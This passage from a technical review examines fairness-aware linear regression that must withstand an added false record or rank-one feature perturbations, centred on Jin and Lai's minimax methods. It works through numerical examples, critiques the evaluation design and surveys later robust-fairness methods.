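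Even a joint fit controls only the kind of fairness the analyst chose. In Rivas and Frank's ordinary model, the true-positive rate on clean data was 12 percentage points higher for men than for women. With the fairness limit, it was 3 points lower for men than for women, partly because the men's rate fell.

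## Fitting a fair regression against one worst-case added point

Jin and Lai (2023), in *Fairness-Aware Regression Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, look for a regression that stays accurate and fair when an attacker adds one false record. The attacker sees the whole table and chooses the record's features x₀, its response y₀ and the group it claims to belong to. The features and response together may have an ℓ₂ norm of at most η, the same limit that Li and colleagues set in their attack on a single least-squares coefficient. (Jin and Lai's defence against rank-one changes to the features is the subject of the next section.)

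The analyst wants the coefficients β that solve the minimax problem

min over β, max over (x₀, y₀, group) of: mean squared error + γ · fairness gap,

where both terms include the false record. The fairness weight γ is the λ of the paper. Jin and Lai take this gap in mean squared errors from Chi and colleagues, because many other fairness measures suit only classifiers.

As in the worst-case fits described earlier, the analyst chooses β before the attacker responds, whereas in a poisoning attack the attacker acts before the model is fitted. This difference affects what the experiments can show.

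### The worst record for a given model

For a fixed β, the false record affects the objective only through its group and its squared error e² = (y₀ − x₀ᵀβ)². Up to sign, the error is the inner product of (x₀, y₀) and (β, −1). So e² reaches its maximum, η²(1 + ‖β‖²), when the record is parallel to (β, −1), and is zero when the two are orthogonal.

Let n₁ and n₂ be the group sizes, n their total, and S₁ and S₂ the sums of squared residuals on the genuine records. If the false record joins group 1, the objective is

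(S₁ + S₂ + e²)/(n + 1) + γ · |(S₁ + e²)/(n₁ + 1) − S₂/n₂|.

An absolute value is the larger of a quantity and its negative, so the objective is the larger of two formulas, one with +γ times the difference and one with −γ times it. Each is a straight line in e², so it is highest at one end of the range, and the attacker only has to consider e² = 0 and the maximum. If the added point joins group 2 instead, there are two more formulas with the groups swapped. The largest of the four is the exact worst case.

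As an example, take 200 people in two equal groups, with γ = 0.2, S₁ = 100, S₂ = 150, ‖β‖² = 5 and η = 5. The largest possible e² is 25 × 6 = 150.

| Group the false record joins | Group assumed to have the larger error | Highest value of the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.19 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.80 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.60 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.38 |

The attacker puts the added point in group 2, which the model already fits less well. The mean squared error rises from 1.25 to 1.99 and the gap from 0.5 to 1.97, so the objective rises from 1.35 to 2.38. If β is (1, 2), the added point has features of 2.04 and 4.08 and a response of −2.04, while the model predicts 10.2.

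When the groups are unequal in size, the attacker may prefer the smaller one even if the model fits it better. Suppose group 1 has 20 people and group 2 has 180, with the same mean squared errors of 1 and 1.5 as before. Adding the point to group 1 raises the objective to 3.51, compared with 2.45 for group 2, because a single record counts for more in a small group.

A tester can use these formulas to audit any linear model, however the analyst fitted it. The formulas use only the two sums of squared residuals, the group sizes and the length of β.

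### When a perfectly fitted record does more harm

The attacker can also widen the gap by adding a false record that the model predicts exactly, which lowers the better-served group's average error. The record also lowers the overall error, which the attacker wants to raise, so this can help the attacker only if γ is large.

In the formula where group 1 is better served and the false record joins it, the slope in e² is 1/(n + 1) − γ/(n₁ + 1). This is negative when γ exceeds (n₁ + 1)/(n + 1), which is about 0.502 for two groups of 100. Above that value, a larger error on the false record would reduce the γ-weighted gap by more than it raised the overall error. The attacker's best record of this kind therefore has zero error, which means it lies at right angles to (β, −1).

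But the attacker can still add a record with a large error to the other group, which is usually much more harmful. With equal groups, the perfectly fitted record can be the attacker's best choice only if the largest squared error the attacker can cause is smaller than the sum of the two groups' mean squared errors. That sum is 2.5 in the example, so at γ = 0.8 the budget η would have to be below about 0.5, a tenth of its value in the example. With η = 0.4, the perfectly fitted record raises the objective only from 1.650 to 1.652, whereas with η = 5 a badly fitted record raises it to 3.57.

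A defence that looks for large residuals would never find a perfectly fitted record, but based on these numbers, missing it would do very little harm.

### Finding the model

The analyst now needs the β that minimizes the largest of the four formulas. Each formula is quadratic in β because it depends on β only through ‖β‖², S₁ and S₂.

As in a fair regression without an attacker, the problem is convex when γ is small enough. The limit on γ is the smaller group's size divided by n + 1, which is just under a half for equal groups. Within this limit, all four formulas are convex in β, and so is their maximum, so a general-purpose convex solver finds the best model.

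For larger γ, some formulas give one group's errors a negative weight and may no longer be convex. Jin and Lai split the problem into four sub-problems, each of which minimises one formula over the β for which that formula is the largest. Each sub-problem has a quadratic objective, possibly non-convex, and three quadratic constraints. Problems of this type are NP-hard in general.

They get around this with a known sufficient condition for a global minimum. The formula assumed to be largest, g, is at least as large as each of the other three wherever the constraints hold. Subtracting non-negative multiples of the differences between g and the other formulas from g gives a function that never exceeds g there. If some multiples make this function convex, and it is flat and equal to g at a permitted point β\*, then β\* is its lowest point, so g cannot be lower at any other permitted β.

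The new function equals g at β\* only if, for each of the other three formulas, either the multiple or the lead is zero. This leaves 2³ = 8 cases to check.

If all three multiples are zero, the solution is a weighted ridge regression. When the false record joins group 2 and group 2 has the larger error, for example, it is

β = (w₁X₁ᵀX₁ + w₂X₂ᵀX₂ + w₂η²I)⁻¹ (w₁X₁ᵀy₁ + w₂X₂ᵀy₂),

with w₁ = 1/(n + 1) − γ/n₁ and w₂ = 1/(n + 1) + γ/(n₂ + 1). In the example with 200 people, each genuine record in group 2 counts about 2.3 times as much as one in group 1.

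If one multiple is positive, two formulas tie, and the solution mixes their equations in a proportion that makes the formulas equal. The paper's expression for this case has a minus sign between the two formulas' response terms, but the optimality condition gives a plus. If two multiples are positive, the solution requires two mixing proportions. If all three are positive, the three equations either determine ‖β‖², S₁ and S₂ directly or have no solution.

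The algorithm goes through the cases for each sub-problem and keeps the β with the smallest worst case. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a β that fails it might still be the best.

Jin and Lai's proof for the cases with ties also requires a minimum budget:

η² ≥ max{ (n + 1)v₁ / (n₁(n₁ + 1)), (n + 1)v₂ / (n₂(n₂ + 1)) },

where v₁ and v₂ are the largest eigenvalues of X₁ᵀX₁ and X₂ᵀX₂. This guarantees that some mixture of the tied formulas is convex. It is an odd requirement for a defence, since the guarantee covers strong attackers but not weak ones. When γ is small enough for all four formulas to be convex, an analyst can ignore it.

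### How close this is to ridge regression

At γ = 0 there is no fairness term, and the worst-case objective is

(‖y − Xβ‖² + η²(1 + ‖β‖²)) / (n + 1).

Minimising this is exactly ridge regression with λ = η², so the attacker's budget sets the size of the penalty on large coefficients, as it did in adversarial training.

With a fairness term and equal groups, the attacker joins whichever group has the larger error on genuine records, provided the attacker can cause a larger squared error than the average genuine record has. The worst-case objective is then almost the same as that of an ordinary fair regression with a ridge penalty. The matching λ is about η²(1 + 2γ), which is 35 in the example, compared with 25 without the fairness term.

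The natural baseline for this method is therefore a fair regression with an ordinary ridge penalty chosen by cross-validation, which Jin and Lai's one-point experiments do not include. They compare the robust model with an unpenalized fair regression with the same γ and, on the synthetic data, also with ordinary least squares.

### Three data sets

The last two columns of the table compare the smallest budget the proof allows with the average length of a record, counting both its features and its response.

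| Data | Records in each group | Features | Response | Minimum η | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 100 and 100 | 5 | Generated | 15.98 | 29.08 |
| Law school | 999 and 824 | 8 | Undergraduate grade average | 2.44 | 2.86 |
| Medical insurance | 662 and 676 | 5 | Medical expenses | 1.58 | 2.34 |

The minimum is below the average length in all three, so the proof covers an attacker who adds a false record as long as the average genuine one. The groups in the law-school and insurance data are men and women. Jin and Lai present the insurance data as real, but *HealthIns* (2020), which probably documents the same table of 1,338 records, describes the data as simulated.

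In the synthetic data, the features are uniform between 0 and 10 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. Every coefficient is 1 in the first group and 1.1 in the second, and each response in the first group also has 1 added to it. Jin and Lai generated 500 data sets with different noise and set η to the average length, 29.08. At both γ = 0.2 and γ = 0.8, the robust model had a smaller gap than the ordinary fair regression and a similar R². The ordinary fair regression did better than least squares.

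The experiments on the law-school and insurance data used three budgets: the minimum budget, the average length and 1.5 times the average length. Each was tested with a range of γ values. At the smaller budgets, the robust model had a lower mean squared error and a smaller gap than the ordinary fair regression.

On the insurance data at 1.5 times the average length, however, the robust model had the larger mean squared error. Jin and Lai attribute this to the power of the added record. Judging by the ridge comparison, the robust model probably limits the gap by shrinking its coefficients so much that it predicts genuine patients' expenses less accurately. At that budget η² is 12.3, and the matching λ rises from about 12 at γ = 0 to about 135 at γ = 5, the top of the range they plotted.

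The ℓ₂ limit also allows implausible records, although Jin and Lai introduce it partly to rule out obvious outliers. In the synthetic data at γ = 0.2, the worst record has a value of about 11.9 for every feature, while genuine values don't exceed 10. Its response is about −11.5, while genuine responses average about 27. Checking the range of each column would be enough to reject it. In the insurance data, the formula can also produce a fractional number of children or a smoking status between yes and no. An attacker who had to submit a valid record would do less damage than the formula predicts.

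### What the scores measure

Jin and Lai fitted the rival models to the clean data, then added the false record and computed each model's mean squared error and fairness gap on the resulting table. The false record did not affect the rival models' coefficients, so these scores do not measure the harm done by training on it.

They mostly measure each model's error on the false record. A good model should have a large error there, because the record contradicts the true relation between the features and the response.

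The table shows how much this matters for the synthetic data. It gives approximate values for γ = 0.2 and η = 29.08, calculated from the distributions above instead of a random sample. By symmetry, all five coefficients are equal.

| Model fitted to clean data | Each coefficient | Error and gap on genuine records | Error and gap with the false record included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fair regression | 1.068 | 1.7 and 0 | 29.9 and 56.1 |
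| Robust fair regression | 1.035 | 2.4 and 2.7 | 29.2 and 55.9 |

When the score includes the false record, the robust model is slightly better on both measures. For the 200 genuine people it is worse on both, since shrinking the coefficients increases the errors of the second group, whose true coefficients are larger. The false record alone contributes about 27 of the 29.2 points of the robust model's mean squared error. (The gaps in Jin and Lai's plots are much smaller than these, between 5.5 and 8.5 for γ = 0.2, so the plots may show square roots.)

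The comparison would have come out differently if the ordinary fair regression had been trained on the tampered data. At γ = 0.2, fitting it to the 200 genuine records and this false one gives coefficients of 1.035, the same model as the robust regression.

This happens whenever γ is small enough for the four formulas to be convex and one of them is strictly the largest at the solution. The false record is the worst possible one there, so adjusting it after a tiny change in β makes no difference to the objective to first order. The objective with the record held fixed therefore also has zero gradient at the robust coefficients, and because it is convex, those coefficients minimize it. In such cases, the experiment compares a model that was in effect fitted to the false record with one that was not, and scores both on a table that contains that record.

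The minimax guarantee still holds for the problem as stated. If β stays fixed, no single added record within the budget can raise the objective above the calculated value. This could help an analyst who expects a finished model to be judged on a table that an opponent can add to. The method helps less if the table is already poisoned when the analyst receives it, because it prepares the model for another false record without removing the influence of the first.

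To test protection against poisoning, one would fit every model, including the robust one, to the tampered table and score each on clean records. Jagielski and colleagues measured poisoning this way, and *Adversarial Bias* also keeps a separate evaluation set for its attacks on fairness. Jin's doctoral thesis, *Robust Statistical Inference with Privacy and Fairness Constraints* (2023), includes the same experiments and proposes as future work a related measurement, the largest change in a fairness measure that an attack on the training data can cause.

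## Fitting a fair regression against worst-case changes to the features

Jin and Lai also consider an attacker who edits the existing table instead of adding a record to it. This attacker sees the whole table and adds a rank-one matrix Δ = cdᵀ to the feature matrix, but leaves the responses and group labels unchanged. The budget η limits the Frobenius norm of Δ. The analyst solves the same minimax problem as before, choosing β first.

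### Splitting the budget between two groups

For a fixed β, the change affects the objective only through the vector Δβ, whose length is at most η‖β‖. As in the worst-case fits described earlier, restricting the attacker to rank-one changes does not weaken the attack, because the matrix vβᵀ/‖β‖² produces any vector v up to that length. This argument fails if the analyst refits the model after the change. Li and colleagues study a rank-one attack in which the analyst does refit, and they leave the unrestricted version to future work.

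Let R₁ and R₂ be the lengths of the two groups' residual vectors, n₁ and n₂ the group sizes and n their total. If the attacker uses η₁ on the rows of group 1 and η₂ on those of group 2, with η₁² + η₂² = η², each group's residual vector can become longer or shorter by its share of the budget times ‖β‖. (It cannot become shorter than zero.) The objective is the larger of

(1/n + γ/n₁)R₁² + (1/n − γ/n₂)R₂² and (1/n − γ/n₁)R₁² + (1/n + γ/n₂)R₂².

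The attacker now has only one number to choose, η₁. Jin and Lai prove that as η₁ goes from 0 to η, the damage rises to a single peak and then falls, so a simple search finds the worst split.

In an example with 200 people in two equal groups, the residual lengths are 10 and 12, ‖β‖ = 2 and η = 1. The attacker can change the predictions by a vector of length 2.

| Fairness weight γ | Group 1's residual length after the attack | Group 2's residual length after the attack | Objective before and after |
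|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10.62 | 13.90 | 1.31, 1.69 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 14 | 1.44, 1.96 |
| 0.8 | 9.68 | 13.97 | 1.57, 2.26 |

At γ = 0.5, group 1's weight in the second formula is zero, so the whole budget goes to group 2. The mean squared error rises from 1.22 to 1.48 and the gap from 0.44 to 0.96. Every residual in group 2 grows by a sixth. For a person whose residual was 1.2, this takes a change of length 0.1 to their features, which would be hard to notice.

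Narrower access makes the attack much weaker. For example, an attacker who can edit only one record in group 2, with a residual of 3, can raise that residual to 5 and the objective to 1.60. An attacker who can edit only feature j can change the predictions by a length of η|β_j| instead of η‖β‖. A tester who knows which feature is exposed should use that smaller number.

At γ = 0.8, the attacker makes the predictions for group 1 more accurate. Group 1's weight in the second formula, 1/n − γ/n₁, is negative once γ exceeds that group's share of the data. Shortening its residuals then helps the attacker, because the wider gap outweighs the lower overall error. In this example the attacker gains only 0.01 compared with using the whole budget on group 2. But at γ = 5, with equal groups, similar residual lengths and a small budget, about 40 per cent of the squared budget would go to improving the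 better-served group's fit. That improvement and the damage to the other group's fit would nearly cancel in the overall error, but both would widen the gap, so a tester who monitored only the overall error could miss the attack.

### When the best model is easy to find

The problem is convex if γ is at most the smaller group's share of the data, as it is without an attacker. The analyst can place a fine grid over η₁, write down both formulas at each grid point and use a general-purpose solver to minimise the largest of them. This gives the global optimum, up to the fineness of the grid. At γ = 0 the problem reduces to minimising ‖r‖ + η‖β‖, one of the worst-case fits from the section on perturbed inputs.

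With equal groups and γ = 0.5, the mean squared error plus half the gap equals the larger of the two groups' errors, so the robust fit minimises max(R₁, R₂) + η‖β‖. For example, suppose each group has 100 people and one feature whose squares add up to 100. The true coefficient is 1 in group 1 and 2 in group 2, and noise alone gives each group a mean squared error of 1. An ordinary fair regression chooses a coefficient of 1.5. The feature matrix has a single singular value, σ = 14.1, and the table gives the robust fit at three fractions of σ.

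| Budget | Robust coefficient | Clean errors of groups 1 and 2 | Worst-case objective, robust fit | Worst-case objective, ordinary fair fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2σ | 1.5 | 1.25 and 1.25 | 2.38 | 2.38 |
| 0.5σ | 1.0 | 1.00 and 2.00 | 4.50 | 4.75 |
| 0.8σ | 0 | 2.00 and 5.00 | 5.00 | 7.92 |

At the smallest budget, the fair and robust models are the same. At 0.5σ, the robust model lowers the worst case by only 5 per cent and creates a gap of 1 on clean data, where the fair model has none. At 0.8σ, the robust model doesn't use the feature. An analyst who overestimates the attacker can therefore get a model that is less accurate and less fair than the unprotected one.

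### Larger fairness weights

For larger γ, the problem may not be convex, and Jin and Lai break it into sub-problems according to which formula is larger and whether a group's residual vector is shorter than η‖β‖. They show that if β is bounded, each sub-problem is weakly convex in β and weakly concave in η₁. Adding a large enough multiple of the squared length of its argument makes a weakly convex function convex, and subtracting such a multiple makes a weakly concave function concave.

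For pieces of this kind, Jin and Lai use an algorithm from Liu, Rafique and colleagues' *First-order Convergence Theory for Weakly-Convex-Weakly-Concave Min-max Problems* (2018). At each step, the algorithm adds a penalty for moving away from the current β and η₁. If the penalty is strong enough, the step has a single solution, which standard methods can approximate. The algorithm moves to that approximate solution, centres the penalty there and repeats. Jin and Lai ignore the constraints that define each sub-problem while they solve it, then check whether the solution satisfies them.

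The algorithm is guaranteed to find only a nearly stationary point, which may not give the best model. Such a point is close to one where small changes to β or to the split bring almost no improvement for either side. Liu and colleagues note that finding a true saddle point, where neither side can improve at all, is NP-hard in general. Their proof also assumes that the permitted region contains a point that the two sides' improving directions never lead away from, wherever the two sides start. Jin and Lai do not prove this for their problem. They infer that a saddle point exists from the single peak in η₁, but that inference also requires a suitable shape in β, such as convexity, which may be missing when γ is large.

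Solving each sub-problem first and checking its constraint afterwards can also miss the best model. In the one-feature example with a small budget, the coefficient that minimises group 1's worst-case error is close to 1, but group 2 has the larger error there, so it fails the check. The coefficient that minimises group 2's error is close to 2, where group 1 has the larger error, so it fails too. The best coefficient is 1.5, where the two formulas are equal, and neither sub-problem finds it. The grid method does find it, because γ is small enough here for that method to work. For larger γ, an analyst should add candidates where the formulas are equal, as Jin and Lai do in their method for one added point.

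One of their formulas also overstates the attack. When the budget could remove all of the better-served group's error, the formula sets that error to zero but still assumes the attacker can use the entire budget on the other group. In the example with 200 people, at γ = 0.8 and η = 5, it gives a worst case of 6.29, while the true value is 6.02. The result is still a valid upper limit, but minimising it gives a fit designed for a slightly stronger attacker than the budget allows.

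### Results on law students and medical expenses

Jin and Lai tested the method on the law-school and insurance data, with budgets of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 times the smallest singular value of the training features. They scored it as they did in their one-point experiments, but the scores are easier to interpret here because they measure the effect of altering the inputs to a finished model.

The robust model almost always had a lower mean squared error and a smaller gap than the ordinary fair regression with the same γ. The exception was the insurance data with a budget of 0.8σ and γ = 5.2, where the robust model had the higher mean squared error. At that γ, widening the gap by 0.01 adds as much to the objective as raising the overall error by 0.052, so limiting the worst-case gap makes the fit much less accurate. The large budget also favours small coefficients, as in the one-feature example.

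Another comparison on the insurance data, at 0.5σ, included two fair regressions from other researchers, one linear and one that fits curves with a kernel. The kernel model did best on the clean table, with a gap of 0.0043. On the altered table, its gap grew more than sixfold, to 0.028, and its mean squared error also rose. The fair linear model got worse in a similar way. With a suitable γ, the robust model had both a low error and a small gap.

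In the plots in *Adversarially Robust Fairness-Aware Regression*, the earlier conference version by Jin and Lai, the models' mean squared errors lay between 0.245 and 0.250 on the clean table and between 0.2645 and 0.269 on the altered one, so the attack raised the error by about 8 per cent. All gaps on the altered table, including the robust model's, were above 0.012, nearly three times the kernel model's gap on the clean table. The plot for the clean table leaves out the robust model, so it does not show how much worse that model performs when nobody attacks.

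The clean gaps are also too small to rank the models. If the residuals are roughly Gaussian with a mean squared error of 0.25, the gap between groups of 662 and 676 people has a standard error of about 0.019. A measured gap of 0.0043 could come from a model with no gap in the wider population or from one with a gap of 0.03. This sampling noise does not explain the widening under attack, which compares the same people before and after. *Wasserstein projection distance for fairness testing of regression models* (2025) develops a test of whether a disparity is statistically significant and describes such testing as underexplored for regression.

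### Choosing γ and η

A good upper limit for γ is the better-served group's share of the data. At that value, without an attacker, the fit minimises the other group's error. A larger γ can narrow the gap further only by making predictions worse for the better-served group, and they may get worse for the other group too. In the insurance comparison, each group made up about half of the data, and γ ranged from 0.5 to 1.2. As γ increased, the ordinary fair model's gap fell and its overall error rose, which fits this explanation. The tests at different budgets used larger values on these data, from about 1.5 to 5.

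Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, study the same gap for two groups that must share one linear model. They trace the best compromises between accuracy and fairness by weighting the groups' errors with nonnegative weights that sum to one. In their setting, the model with equal errors lies between the two groups' own best models, so some pair of these weights produces it. If the noise is equally large in both groups, γ therefore never has to exceed the better-served group's share to close the gap. If a gap remains at that value, one group is probably harder to predict, and better features for that group would help more than a larger γ.

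Fallah and colleagues also show that sampling error can affect one group much more than the other, so a fit to limited data may favour a different group than the analyst intended. When the groups' coefficients are similar, they recommend collecting data from each group in proportion to its weight times a measure of how much its features vary. When the coefficients differ greatly, they recommend making the two samples closer in size.

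The budget η, like the radius in adversarial training, should be based on what an attacker could change, with the features on a common scale. Dividing η by √n gives the typical change per record. Shifting one standardised feature by 0.1 takes a budget of 0.1 × √1338 ≈ 3.7 for all 1,338 people in the insurance data, or 0.1 × √50 ≈ 0.7 for 50 of them.

A fraction of the smallest singular value, σ, is a poor choice of attack budget. This value is a threshold for attacks on a model that the analyst then refits, but not when β is fixed. If the analyst adds a near-copy of an existing feature, σ and any budget based on it fall almost to zero, although the attacker has lost no access. Jin and Lai list deleting a feature among the changes that a rank-one attack covers, but none of the budgets they tested allowed it. Deletion requires a budget equal to the length of the column, which is never less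 than σ.

Once both ranges are known, the analyst can fit a few models and use the formulas above to compute each group's clean and worst-case error. A model is worth choosing only if it lowers the worst-case error enough to justify its clean errors.

The method covers a linear model with two groups of people and an attacker who does not change the group labels. Changing a label can do as much harm as changing features. In the example with 200 people, moving one person with a residual of 3 from group 1 to group 2 widens the gap from 0.44 to 0.60. The attacker who edited a single record in group 2 used the full feature budget to reach the same gap.

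### Later methods

More recent work removes some of these limits, usually by changing the definition of fairness. Manoj and Patel (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Linear Regression With Block Lewis Weights*, minimise the largest mean squared error of any group, for any number of groups. This problem is convex whatever the group sizes, and their algorithm comes within a chosen percentage of the global optimum. The number of linear systems it solves grows roughly with the cube root of the number of features or groups, whichever is smaller. They also minimise a family of objectives between the average and the largest error, for analysts who do not want one very noisy group to determine the fit.

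Manoj and Patel do not consider an attacker, but the argument from the start of this section can be used to add one. An attacker with budget η raises the largest group error most by using the whole budget on a single group. The robust version therefore minimises the largest value of (R_g + η‖β‖)/√n_g over the groups g, and this problem is still convex. Making the better-served groups worse does not lower this objective, so it seems a better starting point than Jin and Lai's when there are several groups or the groups are very unequal.

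Other papers limit the attacker by a Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the data points must move to turn one distribution into another. A Frobenius budget of η on n rows allows a Wasserstein distance of up to η/√n (in the version that averages squared movements), so this attacker is closely related to Jin and Lai's. *From Fragile to Certified* (2025) audits group fairness under the worst such change and, like Jin and Lai, keeps group membership and responses fixed.

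Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Through the Lens of Structural Causal Models*, aim for individual fairness, where similar people get similar predictions. They use a causal model to work out what a person's features would have been with a different sensitive attribute, and set the distance between the two versions to zero. In one example, gender affects education and both affect income. A man with scores of 1 for education and income would, as a woman, have had scores of 0 and −2. An ordinary distance between these two versions is 4, but theirs is zero. For linear causal models and suitable losses, the worst case becomes an exact penalty on the coefficients, so the analyst doesn't need to search for the attack. The protection depends on the causal model, which usually has to be estimated.

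*Fair Regression under Demographic Parity* (2026) combines the Huber loss with demographic parity (also called statistical parity). In its simulations, which use heavy-tailed errors with outliers, enforcing parity reduces accuracy more when the groups' responses differ more. These outliers are random errors in the responses, so the results provide little evidence about how the method handles deliberate changes to the features.

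*Multigroup Robustness* (Hu, Peale and Shen, 2024) is the closest successor for data that may already be poisoned. In a shared model, false records about one group can also change the predictions for everyone else. The paper's method adjusts an existing model so that, up to a small error, each group's average prediction can change only as much as that group's data have changed. Groups may overlap, and the attacker may add, delete or relabel records before the fit. In tests on census data, the method protected groups against changes to other groups' records without reducing accuracy. The guarantee covers yes-or-no responses and average predictions. It does not limit the gap in squared errors, because a group's average prediction can stay the same while the predictions for its members become much less accurate.
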